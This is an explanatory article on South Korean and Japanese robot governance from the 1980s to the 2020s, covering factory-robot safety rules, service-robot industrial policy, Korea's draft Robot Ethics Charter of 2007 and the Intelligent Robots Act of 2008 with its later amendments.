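# South Korean and Japanese robot governance and its legacy for AI regulation

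## Background: why two governments made rules for robots before 2007

South Korea and Japan were among the first countries to make government policy for robots that live and work among people. Between 2003 and 2015 they produced a draft ethics charter, a statute to promote the robot industry, zones for testing robots in public, safety guidelines and a national strategy. South Korea's parliament then passed a general law on artificial intelligence in December 2024, effective January 2026, and Japan's passed one in May 2025. It is unclear how much of the robot policy survives in those laws, or whether distinctively Korean or Japanese beliefs about machines shaped the policy or the laws. Shortly before the first robot documents were written, there was a gap in safety law and not yet a market for these robots.

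### Robots behind fences and robots among people

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's world body, defines an "industrial robot" as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine with at least three axes of movement that does industrial work, such as a welding arm in a car plant. A "service robot" does something useful for people or equipment outside manufacturing, partly or wholly by itself. Vacuum cleaners, hospital guides and robot pets all count. Ju (2011) notes in *지능형 로봇에 대한 안전관리 발전방안*, a Korean paper on robot safety management, that the federation called its service robot definition provisional because no international one existed. Korean officials more often wrote of "intelligent robots", machines that perceive their surroundings, judge the situation and move by themselves, and they mostly meant service robots.

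The law covered only factory robots. Japan's labour ministry added industrial robots to its workplace safety rules in 1983, after a run of deaths and injuries. Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, who reviewed the change in *Labor Law*, considered it rather late. The rules defined an industrial robot as a machine that has a manipulator and a memory, and moves the manipulator automatically according to stored data. Employers had to write procedures for anyone teaching the robot its movements from within its reach, and give those workers a way to stop it. They also had to use fences, railings or other measures to prevent collisions while the robot ran. In the Ministry of Labour's *Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health* (1972), the robot section comes shortly after those on crushing machines and rolling mills, which suggests that officials saw robots as another kind of dangerous machinery. Korea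 has a similar rule. The 2016 revision, which Hyundai Robotics publishes in English as *Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, normally requires a fence at least 1.8 metres high, though the labour minister can accept recognised safety standards instead.

Industrial robots are fenced off because they can kill workers. Ju counts eleven deaths from industrial robots in Korea between 2002 and 2009, nine of them in manufacturing. In many of these cases, a worker stepped inside the robot's range to straighten a part or fix a stalled machine, and the arm moved.

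Japan's national safety standards specified how manufacturers should keep robots and humans apart. Komatsu (2004) pointed out in *Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology*, written for the Japanese government's science-policy institute, that they therefore could not apply to personal robots, which have to work near people. In Korea, Cho (2004), in *지능형 로봇* ("Intelligent Robots"), found almost no standards for anything but industrial machines. Skilled technicians run factory robots and can tell the manufacturer what they need, whereas many future robots would belong to untrained consumers. The Japan Robot Association's *Summary Report on Technology Strategy for Creating a "Robot Society" in the 21st Century* (2001) identifies this difference as something that could slow the growth of the whole market. General laws on defective products and accidents applied to household robots,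 but no statute dealt specifically with them.

Korea introduced two national standards on service-robot safety in 2006, one setting out design principles and the other a method for assessing and reducing risk. Japan kept its rule separating people from industrial robots in factories until December 2013. The labour ministry then amended it to permit them to work together, according to *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* (Saito, Hoshi and colleagues, 2015).

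### What the two states wanted from service robots

Japan had a large lead in industrial robots. At the end of 2004 it had 356,483 of the 847,764 in use worldwide, or 42%, while Korea had 51,302, according to UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005). Japan's share is somewhat overstated because its statistics, like Korea's, included simpler machines that most other countries left out. Komatsu put Japan's share of world production at about 60%. But demand for industrial robots had peaked in 1991 and then stagnated, according to Shibata's *An overview of human interactive robots for psychological enrichment* (2004), and manufacturers needed new markets.

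The Japan Robot Association forecast a total robot market of about 3 trillion yen in 2010 and 8 trillion in 2025, with homes making up roughly half in both years. The household market would therefore be about 1.5 trillion yen in 2010. Komatsu estimated that it was worth 5 billion yen in 2003, four years after Sony's robot dog AIBO started it. To meet the forecast, the household market would have had to grow 300-fold in seven years.

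Ageing was the public reason for developing robots. Toyota (2004) introduced its "partner robots" by citing falling birth rates, an ageing population and concerns about future labour supply, and Komatsu wanted state projects to concentrate on nursing care and on helping old people live independently. The need was real, but few products could yet meet it. In Komatsu's list of personal robots, those on sale included a vacuum cleaner, a guard robot, AIBO and a device that helps people eat, while the robotic hospital room, robotic guide dog, intelligent wheelchair and walking trainer were still in development.

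Komatsu was also sceptical about the robot boom. He argued that Japan's strength lay in sensor-equipped factory machines, whose technology dated from the 1960s to the early 1980s. Household robots depend much more on software, networking and human interfaces, where he thought the United States was already ahead. He added that a boom that produced nothing useful could end in public disappointment.

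Korea's robot industry was much smaller than Japan's. *로봇산업* ("The Robot Industry", *Journal of Korean Electronics*, 2007) reports a 2004 survey in which Japan had 28% of the world robot market, the United States 22%, Germany 18%, Italy 11% and Korea 3%. The Korean government had nonetheless chosen intelligent robots in 2003 as one of ten "next-generation growth engines", industries it meant to build up for export. Its targets for 2013 were 15% of the world market, output of 30 trillion won, exports of 20 billion dollars and 100,000 new jobs. Low birth rates and rapid ageing were also part of Korea's argument for robots, but mainly as evidence that there would be customers.

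The South Korean government's confidence came from its success with broadband. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, it relied on high technology for the country's recovery, and within about five years 72% of households had fast internet, according to Onishi's New York Times article *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home* (2006). The Ministry of Information and Communication planned to repeat that success with robots. Its "ubiquitous robotic companion" would do most of its processing on remote computers and download its abilities over the network, so the robot itself could be simple and cheap. UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) reported expected prices of 1,000 to 2,000 dollars.

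### The robot in every home

This plan produced the most quoted forecast of the period. Onishi reported that the information ministry predicted a robot in every South Korean household between 2015 and 2020, and that Oh Sang Rok, who managed the ministry's service-robot project, had a personal goal of 2010. Other sources gave different dates. We Make Money Not Art, in *In 2020, every Korean household will have a robot*, quoted the minister, Chin Dae-je, as saying 2020, while an article excerpted by Econlib (2006) gave the ministry's target as 2013. The target date for becoming one of the world's top three robot producers also varied. Cho gave 2007, Chin gave 2010, and by 2006 Oh was aiming for 2013. These dates may not all refer to the same measure, but the target clearly moved later.

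The trials were small at first. In late 2005 the ministry placed three types of robot in 64 randomly chosen households and two post offices, and Oh called the results mixed. Onishi reported that the next round would reach 650 households and 20 public places, while UPI, a few months later, gave the figures as 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens. Kim Mun Sang, who directed a joint government and industry robotics centre, told Onishi that networked robots still lacked a "killer app", a use compelling enough to make people buy one, and that conditions would not be right for another five to ten years.

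Kim was more accurate than the ministry. According to figures Ju cites, Korea's robot market was worth about 896 billion won in 2008, making it the fifth largest in the world. To reach 30 trillion won by 2013, it would have had to grow more than thirtyfold in five years. The household robot that did catch on was the vacuum cleaner, with Korean sales of 440 billion won in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily (2025). Even at a low average price of 500,000 won, that is 880,000 machines a year in a country of roughly 22 million households, so Korea was never close to having a robot in every home by 2020.

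The export plan did not work out for robot vacuums either. The Chinese firm Roborock held 46.5% of Korea's own market in the first half of 2024, according to Daum News's *Samsung, LG's belated robot vacuum entries aim to counter Chinese dominance*. A year later the world's five largest makers were all Chinese, according to The Investor's *Chinese makers lead on scale and speed*. Japan kept more of its original strength, but in the industrial robots it was already good at. Its factories had 435,299 of them in 2023, according to IFR's *Record 435,000 robots now working in Japan's factories* (2024).

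### How a ministry steers without penalties

Four legal terms are needed to follow what the two governments did next.

A *promotion act* is a law meant mainly to build up an industry through plans, funds and agencies, and it places few duties on firms. Under Korea's promotion act for traditional street markets, for example, the government helps pay for roofs and car parks so that stallholders can compete with supermarkets.

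A *basic act* sets out the aims, bodies and plans for a policy field and leaves the detail to decrees, guidelines or later laws. Japan has had a basic act on food education since 2005, for example, but it does not make a poor diet illegal.

Such a statute requires a government-wide *basic plan*, which is renewed at intervals. The plan under the food-education act includes targets such as getting more children to eat breakfast.

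*Soft law* means guidelines, charters and principles that carry no legal penalty. For example, in the summer of 2005 Japan's environment ministry asked offices to set the air conditioning to 28°C and let staff go without ties. Many complied, though the ministry could not fine anyone for refusing.

Companies went along with the Korean robot programme mostly for money and early customers, as the ministry had no power to punish them. The information ministry drew up a timetable and brought together more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to work on it. It then ran the household trials, which gave firms a test bed they could hardly have arranged alone. Government research spending on robots averaged about 80 billion won a year, according to the *Journal of Korean Electronics*, and in 2007 the industry ministry announced that public bodies would buy robots to stimulate demand. Officials also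 considered changing building rules to suit robots, such as by removing door thresholds, relaxing requirements for fire compartments and making robot charging points compulsory.

A firm that ignored all this paid no fine, but it risked missing the grants, the trials and the first orders. The market was so young that firms had few other sources of income. By 2006, Yujin Robot, a leading maker, had sold 100 of its networked prototypes, mostly to universities and research institutes.

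Komatsu urged Japan to use a similar method. A public body would place a fairly large order, with a fixed specification and deadline, and then have the manufacturer maintain the robots for several years and record what went wrong. He thought companies and university laboratories were failing to work together on their own, and that a big enough order would push them to do so. He also wanted the state to write safety standards, because private firms could not do this by themselves. Safety rules were part of industrial policy in this plan, because a cautious hospital has no basis for buying a robot until somebody defines "safe enough".

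Government grants could get prototypes built but could not make families want robots, and the *Journal of Korean Electronics* was blunt about this weakness in November 2007. Yujin's operating loss had grown from 0.9 billion won in 2005 to 2.3 billion in 2006, and reached 2.5 billion in the first half of 2007. Samsung, LG and the telephone companies were holding back. Ministries fought over who led the programme, and some firms and laboratories had presented themselves as robot developers mainly to collect subsidies.

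### Asimov, Sanremo and Fukuoka

The people who later drafted ethical rules for robots could draw on three earlier texts or events, the oldest of which was fiction. In stories of the early 1940s, the American writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. First, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Because the laws are ranked, a robot must refuse an order to hurt someone and must sacrifice itself to save a person.

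The laws are seriously flawed as regulation because they place duties on the robot and none on the company that built it. No machine of 2004 could recognise "harm" in general, let alone weigh it against an order. Ju describes how Korea's standards agency later got around this by turning each law into engineering requirements that a manufacturer can meet and an inspector can check. Protecting humans became collision avoidance, speed limits and the absence of sharp edges. Obedience became an emergency stop that overrides everything else, and self-preservation became mechanical strength and security against unauthorised users. The original laws still kept their appeal, and in 2007 the *Journal of Korean Electronics* described them as the backbone of the ethics charter that Korea's government was preparing.

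A different approach came from Italy. On 30 and 31 January 2004, the robotics school Scuola di Robotica, a robotics laboratory from Pisa and a theological institute in Rome held the first international symposium on "roboethics" at the Villa Nobel in Sanremo, according to the organisers' report, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004). In *Roboethics* (2010), the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, the word's chief promoter, says this was its first official use. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists met robot scientists there, and Veruggio's *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005) includes the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui's summary of their disagreements. Some participants thought their work was purely technical and carried no moral responsibility. Others cared about near-term conduct, such as whether robots would respect social conventions and help the elderly. A third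 group asked about long-run effects, above all the gap between rich and poor countries. The symposium gave the field its subject, which is the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots and does not include the morals of the machines.

A few weeks later, in February 2004, participants at the International Robot Fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. Its three main points are predictions that next-generation robots will coexist with human beings as partners, assist people both physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. Unlike Asimov's laws, these points forbid nothing. They also oblige no one, and they assume the good outcome that the Sanremo participants had been arguing about. The practical part of the declaration, which Veruggio also reproduces, calls for standards so that the public will accept robots, and for public organisations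 to start using them. A few months earlier, Komatsu had asked the Japanese government for much the same two things as a way to sell more robots.

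## Korea's Robot Ethics Charter, 2007 to 2008

In March 2007, three years after the Fukuoka declaration, South Korea's industry ministry announced that it would write a Robot Ethics Charter, a code of conduct for people who make and use robots. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* suggested that it might be the first government-backed ethical code for robots. The ministry published a draft that year and postponed the charter in 2008.

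### Who drafted the charter, and why

Reports from 2007 differ on the number of drafters. On 7 March, BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007) described a five-member team that included futurists and a science fiction writer. Two months later, Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) described a 12-member task force of scientists, doctors and psychologists. Dawn's *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer* and *Scientists draw code of ethics for robotics* (2007) also gave the number as 12 and added robot developers to the list, but the two articles share so much wording that they should be treated as one report.

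The ministry most likely started with a small group and then enlarged it. On 12 March, TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) reported that a task force still had to review work abroad before producing a draft. Nobody seems to have explained the change at the time, and the later articles don't mention the science fiction writer. The group of twelve is more likely to have written the text. Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University, led it. Ju lists a 2007 document by Kim on enacting the charter, from a robot policy task force at the same university.

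In March the ministry promised a charter within the year. In May the plan was to release it online in early June and print it in elementary school textbooks, but in August the drafters were still writing it and hoped to finish by December.

Officials and drafters gave several reasons for the project. Park Hye-Young, of the ministry's robot team, worried about how people might behave and asked a reporter to imagine someone treating an android as a wife. Shim Hak-bong, who ran the team, told Reuters that the government would seek a national consensus and define the technical and ethical limits of robot development. Kim Dae-won wanted to prepare the public, thinking that people and robots might be living together within ten years and that Koreans would first have to change "our system and national mind."

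By August, Shim was more open about the commercial aim. In *Scientists draw code of ethics for robotics*, he said the charter "reflects our determination to secure the upper hand" in service robots. The trade press had seen it that way from the start. *Robot Ethics Charter Due* (2007), in the Journal of Korean Electronics, opened with the robots that Korean firms were about to sell and the government's targets for the industry. In *Minding the machines*, the law professor Ian Kerr argued that the Korean agenda had little to do with machine intelligence or robot ethics and came from much more traditional motives. He is probably right about the motives, but a ministry that wants to sell robots can also want them to be safe, because families who are afraid of robots won't buy them.

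### The seven chapters of the draft

Ju reproduces the main content of the 2007 draft, with one sentence for each of its seven chapters.

| Chapter | Who has the duty | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aim | Nobody | Affirms human-centred ethics so that humans and robots can live and prosper together |
| 2. Common principles | Humans and robots | Respect the dignity of life between them, and follow information ethics and engineering ethics |
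| 3. Human ethics | Anyone who makes or uses robots | Always judge and decide in a good way |
| 4. Robot ethics | The robot | Obey human commands as a friend, helper and companion, and do not injure people |
| 5. Maker ethics | Manufacturers | Make robots that uphold human dignity, recycle robots and protect information |
| 6. User ethics | Users | Respect robots as friends of humans, and do not illegally modify or abuse them |
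| 7. Implementation | National and local government | Take effective measures to put the charter into practice |

Chapter 1 sets the purpose and imposes no duty. It puts humans at the centre, but Chapter 2 treats robots as having obligations of their own. Read literally, Chapter 2 also implies that a robot has a life whose dignity people must respect. It is unclear what that would mean for a machine, or how a robot could follow engineering ethics, which normally apply to engineers.

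Chapter 3 applies to every maker and user, but it would be hard to break because it contains no test for a "good" decision. A manufacturer who fits a weaker brake to cut the price might sincerely believe that cheaper robots help more people.

Chapter 5 is the closest to ordinary regulation because an inspector could check whether a company takes back old robots or protects the video its robots record. But the draft sets no standard for either duty, such as a limit on how long the company may keep a recording. Chapter 7 is similarly weak because it requires governments to act but names no agency, budget or deadline.

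Chapter 4 is the only chapter written solely for the robot. Reuters expected the charter to follow Asimov's three laws, and the draft keeps parts of them. The robot must obey, and it must not injure anyone. Unlike Asimov, the draft puts these duties in the same sentence without ranking them, though the ban on injury presumably comes first. The draft also leaves out Asimov's rule against letting a person come to harm through inaction, so a care robot that watched its owner choke would comply with Chapter 4 as long as nobody had ordered it to help.

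Asimov's third law, on self-protection, has no equivalent in Chapter 4 either. Instead, Chapter 6 makes the user responsible for not abusing the robot.

The philosopher Rafael Capurro thought that a duty on a robot was meaningless. In *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), he argued that a moral code programmed into a chip has nothing in common with human practical reflection, and that whatever the machine "decides" depends on its programmer. If he is right, Chapter 4 is an instruction to manufacturers to build robots that obey and don't injure people. Korea's standards agency later read Asimov's laws in much this way.

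Capurro's survey of the field includes a broader view from another philosopher, Peter Asaro. "Robot ethics", Asaro noted, can mean the ethics built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, or the ethics of how people treat them. He argued that a good approach would address all three together. The Korean draft touches on each but doesn't connect them. For example, Chapter 4 forbids robots to injure people, but Chapter 5 doesn't make the manufacturer responsible if a robot injures someone.

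### A care robot that films its patient

Suppose a woman buys a care robot for her father, who lives alone after a stroke. The robot films him so it can recognise a fall and call for help. She installs unofficial software that makes it move faster and sends the video to her phone. A stranger gets hold of the recordings. A week later the robot runs into her father in the hallway and breaks his hip.

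Most of the draft applies to this case in some way:

- **The maker (Chapter 5)** must protect the information the robot collects. The company could reply that its own software kept the video safe and the daughter's software did not.
- **The daughter (Chapters 3 and 6)** must decide in a good way and must not modify the robot illegally. She meant well, and the draft does not define which modifications are illegal. Unless another law forbids changing the software on one's own robot, she may have broken no rule at all.
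- **The robot (Chapter 4)** failed in its duty not to injure people, but it was also obeying its owner, and it has no money to pay compensation.
- **The government (Chapter 7)** should have taken "effective measures", whatever those are.

The charter does very little for the father. Chapter 2 protects his dignity in general terms but gives him no right to refuse the filming or have the recordings deleted. Chapter 6 also requires him to respect the robot as a friend if he counts as a user.

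A liability rule has to specify who pays, for what kinds of harm, what the injured person must prove, and how far the daughter's changes reduce the company's share. None of the draft's chapters covers these matters, so the father's lawyer would have to rely on the general law of defective products and accidents.

Codes of ethics don't usually settle compensation, but one idea from the drafting stage would have helped the father's lawyer. According to *Scientists draw code of ethics for robotics*, the drafters wanted people to be able to clearly identify and trace robots. A good record would show whose software was running when the robot hit him. Ju's chapter summaries don't mention traceability.

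### The objections of 2007

Cheon Joon-suck, a student at Sogang University, told Reuters that robot ethics would mean restrictions, and that restrictions imposed before advanced robots existed would slow their development. Kim Jae-jin, a fellow student, disagreed, arguing that films had taught people to expect technology to destroy the future and that a charter could show them that science was safe. Kim Dae-won responded that the charter was meant to help humans and robots coexist, not to restrict robotics.

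The draft supports Kim Dae-won on this point. Nothing in its seven chapters would stop a research project, and the duty to recycle old robots is among its most burdensome requirements. The press did not always make this clear. *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), in the journal *Industrial Robot*, introduced the code as a set of rules for "the robot population" and not for citizens, although five of the seven chapters place duties on people or public authorities.

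Manufacturers complained that the charter would do too little. Min Young-Gi, a manager at their association, did not oppose it but wanted "practical guidelines, not a broad, non-binding declaration". The association needed such guidelines because in July 2007 it had agreed to supply a chain of nursery schools with 8,000 networked robots that would play with children, teach them and provide extra security. A company making robots for nurseries needs to know how sharp a robot's edges may be around three-year-olds, and it cannot work that out from a principle such as "uphold human dignity".

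The ministry gave manufacturers more practical guidance through safety standards. According to Ju, a professor of security studies, it announced five more national standards for service robots in January 2008. They covered electric shock and battery hazards, automatic charging, strength under load, resistance to drops and twisting, and the shape of the robot's body, including gaps that could trap a child's fingers. Ju considered them inadequate because they dealt only with physical hazards and would not prevent harm from a malfunction or a deliberate act. That seems a little harsh, since a malfunctioning robot does less damage if it has no sharp edges.

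Other critics thought the idea was premature. Mark Tilden, who designed the toy robot RoboSapien, applauded the Korean effort but doubted that Asimov's laws were a sensible place to start. In a National Geographic article that Capurro reprints, he said that "giving robots morals is like teaching an ant to yodel". This is a strong objection to Chapter 4, because no robot of 2007 could judge whether an order would lead to an injury. It is a much weaker objection to Chapter 5, because robots were already recording people in their homes, and their makers could protect the recordings without giving the robots morals.

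Chapter 6 attracted a different kind of criticism. The Independent's *Bill of Rights for abused robots* reported that critics had dismissed the new interest in robot ethics as "technological correctness gone mad". It also quoted Jong-Hwan Kim, a leading Korean roboticist, who argued that robots would have their own motivation and emotion, so people should treat them like pets. Capurro found such talk cynical. He objected to spending public money on machines to which people might owe moral duties while doing so little for the six billion people already alive.

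A better argument for Chapter 6 is that an owner who removes a robot's speed limit endangers other people, whether or not robots have feelings. This fits Kim Dae-won's description of robot ethics as part of human ethics. The instruction to respect robots as friends is harder to defend in this way.

The draft also left out military robots. South Korea had unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun in 2006, and its designers hoped it would eventually help guard the border with North Korea. Kim Dae-won said such machines would need separate rules because questions of legal liability might create difficulties for manufacturers. The draft did not resolve liability for household robots either. Excluding military robots avoided a contradiction, since a robot built to shoot intruders cannot comply with a rule against injuring people. But it also left out the machines that worried scientists most,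 according to The Independent.

### The 2008 workshop and the postponement

In 2008 the industry ministry held South Korea's first workshop on the ethics of intelligent robots, in Seoul. Ju reports that the participants supported the general aim. They agreed that the robot industry needed ethics research to sustain its growth, and that the government should balance technology with ethics.

They also concluded that the government should not enact a charter until experts had done more research and the public had reached broad agreement. The open questions included whether a robot is simply a machine that people make and use or a new species, how a charter would fit with the other rules people live by, and how the government should take account of different religions, cultures and social classes. They also included how far the category of "human" extends and what kind of being can have morals.

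The ministry therefore decided to enact the charter in the medium to long term, as part of its five-year planning for the robot industry. The Intelligent Robots Act of 2008 did not require a charter, since Article 18 provides only that the government "may" enact one. Three years later, Ju described the charter as still under discussion and urged the government to hurry so that Korea could lead the writing of an international charter.

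Waiting was reasonable for some of the draft, because the government could hardly tell citizens to respect robots as friends while its own experts were unsure whether a robot was more than a machine. But the practical duties, such as recycling and data protection, did not depend on the answer. A company can protect a patient's video whatever the status of the robot that filmed it. The ministry could have adopted the manufacturers' chapter on its own and added proper standards. Instead, it kept the seven chapters together, which delayed the practical duties pending a consensus on what counts as human.

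### The "South Korean Robot Ethics Charter 2012"

Some academic works cite a "South Korean Robot Ethics Charter 2012" as an official document, but no Korean government issued it. The citations generally lead to a page on a personal WordPress blog, and it is unclear who wrote the text or why. The text has parts on manufacturing standards, owners and users, and robots. The last part claims that Korean law gives robots fundamental rights, including a right to exist without fear of injury or death.

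The text does not match anything the ministry is known to have done. The 2007 draft has a different structure and does not list rights for robots. In 2011, Ju complained that the draft took an almost entirely human perspective, and wanted a future charter to consider robots' right to life, ownership and criminal punishment. Ju was asking for a debate about robot rights, so they were clearly not yet Korean policy.

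If the ministry had changed its mind and enacted a charter the following year, there should be a public record, because the decree under the Intelligent Robots Act requires the minister to consult other ministries and robot organisations beforehand and to publish the charter without delay afterwards. Korean researchers would also have had little reason to present a revised proposal for a charter in 2019, after an attempt to revive the project in 2017. The Act still contains the article on enacting a charter, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English list of contents, but that alone proves little, because the power would remain even if a minister had used it.

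The mistake is understandable, because newspapers around the world reported in 2007 that a charter was coming, and far fewer people outside Korea would have heard that it was postponed. Someone who later searched for the finished document could find an English page with the right title and a plausible date.

The ministry only ever published a draft of the charter, but even careful summaries of Korean policy can suggest that it was in force. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising work by the researcher Danit Gal, lists a "Robots Ethics Charter (revised in 2016)" among the country's policies. It adds that Korea's National Information Society Agency built its 2018 ethics guidelines on that charter. The agency may well have used a revised draft.

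## Korea's Intelligent Robots Act of 2008

South Korea promulgated the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) on 28 March 2008, and it took effect six months later. The act gave the government the power to enact a charter, but it was mostly about building up the robot industry through plans, funds, buildings and agencies. It set almost no safety duties for robot makers, although a lawyer working for those companies had proposed quite a few three years earlier.

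### A lawyer's plan from 2005

In 2005 the Korea Intelligent Robot Industry Association commissioned a study of how Korean law should change to suit service robots. Lee Cheol (2005) summarised the results in *지능형 서비스 로봇* ("Intelligent Service Robots"). Lee argued that no country had yet turned service robots into a real industry, and that Korea would need a special act and sustained state support to do so.

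Under the promotion half of the plan, a central committee would direct policy, and the government would run pilot projects, set up regional clusters and give tax breaks. Public bodies would announce planned purchases in advance and give priority to makers whose products had passed a government quality test. Lee also wanted to amend several other laws so that public health centres would use robots, care insurance would pay for them, and elderly and disabled people would get them free.

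Korean law made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products almost regardless of fault, and Lee feared this could ruin the robot industry in its early stages. Under the proposal, a maker that had completed certification and regular inspections would owe nothing for damage below a fixed sum. The injured person would instead claim from a public scheme, such as a mutual fund that robot firms and the government paid into. For larger claims, makers would have to carry insurance, and the state and the fund would cover much of the premium.

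The safety half sorted robots by how much physical contact they had with people:

- **Little contact:** a robot that does no physical work on people would meet roughly the standards for home appliances.
- **Some contact:** a robot that works on particular people, such as a care robot with one patient, would have limits on its power and a way of avoiding danger. Its users would have to take a safety course.
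- **Most contact:** a robot that works on members of the public would need registration and periodic inspection, and its user would need a licence, much as with a car.

Lee did not regard these rules as a brake on the industry, and called safety management another way of promoting it.

The Act that followed shares much with the first half of this plan. It included quality certification, pilot projects and support for disabled, elderly and poor people to use robots, though it did not promise them free ones. These similarities don't prove that officials worked from Lee's text. The Act did not include the plan's contact tiers, registration or user licences. It also lacked the exemption from liability, at least as the text stood in 2016, so people injured by a robot kept their ordinary claims against its maker.

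### Plans, councils and a charter that nobody had to write

Article 2 wrote the officials' notion of an intelligent robot into law, defining it as a mechanical device that perceives, judges and moves by itself. A robot vacuum that detects a chair leg and steers around it easily meets this definition. A factory arm that only repeats a stored movement seems not to, because it doesn't perceive its surroundings, although Ju thought that, given the technology of the time, the category could include all robots, even industrial ones. A chatbot doesn't qualify because it is not a mechanical device.

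Parliament later widened the definition slightly. Slides on robot taxes from the Korean think tank CFE (2022) quote a version that includes the software needed to run the device. Standalone software still falls outside the definition.

The vagueness of this definition did little harm, because making "intelligent robots" mostly just made a firm eligible for help. It would be a serious fault in a law that imposed many duties.

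Under Article 5, the Act's main working part, the government "shall establish a basic plan every five years". The plan must cover goals, research, infrastructure and the direction of each ministry's robot projects. Each ministry then writes a yearly plan for its own field. If the basic plan called for more robots in hospitals, for example, the health ministry's yearly plan would set out what it intended to do about that. Funding is less certain, since Article 6 obliges the government only to "endeavor" to find it.

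The original Act created no body to make the ministries cooperate, even though they had been fighting over who led the robot programme. In July 2011 parliament added a policy council, where the industry ministry consults the others. Lee had asked for a similar body, but one more clearly responsible for directing policy. The Act's implementing decree also gives the council a working committee.

Article 7 requires the industry ministry to survey the robot business every year. Companies must answer unless they have a special reason not to. This is one of the few duties the Act places on ordinary robot firms, and the 2016 text has no fine for ignoring the survey.

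The charter clause is much weaker than the planning clause. Under Article 18, the government "may enact and promulgate the charter on intelligent robot ethics". The related provisions are oddly firm by comparison. Once there is a charter, the government must take measures to spread it. Every basic plan must cover how to implement it, and the official tasks of the agency that the Act set up for the industry include publicising it.

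According to Ju, the decree adds that a charter should cover the ethical direction of robot technology, along with values and rules of conduct for people who develop, make and use robots. That left the drafters almost completely free, so they could have written strict rules on filming people at home, or none. The decree also provides for a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee, which the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024) still lists among its articles. Sixteen years after the Act, Korea had rules on who should advise on robot ethics and what a charter should cover, but no charter.

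### Certificates, funds and theme parks

The original Articles 9 to 16 created a quality mark for robots. The minister designated certifying bodies, makers applied to them, and a robot that passed could carry the mark. Ju describes the purpose as ensuring quality and helping robots come into wider use.

Another chapter provided for "intelligent robot investment companies", a special type of fund meant to attract private money. Each fund had to put at least half of its capital into the robot business, including at least a tenth of its capital into projects such as developing robots. It could keep the rest in bank deposits or government bonds. A fund with 10 billion won, for example, could borrow no more than 3 billion. A fund could last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more.

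Each fund also had to insure part of its losses with an agency that the minister had authorised. This protected people who invested in robots, but the Act did not require insurance for people hit by one.

The Robotland chapter is about theme parks. A mayor or provincial governor asks the industry minister to designate an area, and then the local government or a public agency submits a building plan with facilities such as robot exhibition halls. Approval of the plan counts as approval under a list of other laws, so the builder doesn't need a separate permit under each. The state can pay for public facilities and sell or lease public land for the project by direct negotiation. If nobody applies for approval of a plan within two years, the designation lapses.

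The Act also set up the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, which does much of the daily work under the Act. It runs the surveys and pilot projects, helps companies start up and export, trains specialists and works on standards. The government chose Daegu as its location in January 2010.

### Who could be punished

The Act's purpose is clearest from its penalties. The following penalties were in force in early 2016, after parliament revised some of them in 2014.

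| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Investing a robot fund's capital in ways the Act does not allow | Five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won |
| Using the name "intelligent robot investment company" without being one | One year in prison or a fine of 10 million won |
| Failing to file a fund's business report, or filing a false one | One year in prison or a fine of 10 million won |
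| Running a Robotland before the minister has confirmed its completion | One year in prison or a fine of 10 million won |
| Obstructing an inspection of a fund, or ignoring the minister's requests about a Robotland | An administrative fine of 3 million won |
| Selling a robot that injures its owner | None under this Act |

Other laws still applied to the last case, but a reader of the Robots Act alone would conclude that financial fraud was the main danger of robots. The original version had two more administrative fines, which parliament deleted in 2016 along with the certification articles. These fines may have punished misuse of the quality mark.

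In 2011 Ju criticised the Act, its decree and its enforcement rule for concentrating on running and promoting the industry. The only provision in them that really addressed safety, Ju wrote, was the plan for a charter, which would have little binding force. Ju wanted parliament either to add enforceable safety clauses or to pass a separate law.

Ju supported this by citing eleven deaths from industrial robots, four of them in 2006, the worst year. The causes included missing fences and machines left on during cleaning or repair.

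These figures are evidence that robots kill people, but they are weak evidence against the Robots Act. Nearly all the victims worked in factories, where workplace safety law is the obvious remedy for a missing fence. For robots outside factories, Ju cited military machines that misfired and a number of predictions. One table of past and expected harms includes the killer robots from a *Terminator* film but no case of a household robot injuring anybody.

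Ju's better argument was that if parliament waited until dangerous robots were already in people's homes, people would be injured before the law took effect. The Act could have addressed this with little burden by making Lee's lowest tier compulsory, since that tier required only that a household robot be about as safe as an appliance such as a toaster.

### What parliament took out and put in

In January 2016 parliament deleted Articles 10 to 16 and replaced Article 9 with a single sentence under which the minister "may" establish policies on robot quality. Testing continued under the Industrial Standardization Act, Korea's general law on product standards, and robots that already had a certificate automatically counted as certified under that law. The certifying bodies had six months to get a new designation, and makers could use the old mark for two years after obtaining it. The change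 was probably just administrative for most makers, but it removed the only part of the Robots Act that involved testing a robot.

Parliament next abolished the chapter on investment companies. It was still in force in early 2016, but the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025) lists it as deleted. Articles 12 to 19 of the decree, whose position suggests they held the detailed rules for the funds, had been deleted by May 2024. It is unclear whether anyone ever set up such a fund or how much money it raised. Parliament would probably have kept the chapter if investors had been using it.

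Under its closing provisions, the whole Act was due to expire on 30 June 2018, which suggests that legislators expected the industry to need about ten years of help. Parliament amended the Act on 12 June 2018, and it is still in force, so that amendment almost certainly extended it. The new expiry date appears to be 30 June 2028.

The plan and survey clauses, the policy council, the charter clause, Robotland and the Institute all survived. The decree also kept an article on recommending the purchase of robots, a weak remnant of the public purchasing Lee had wanted.

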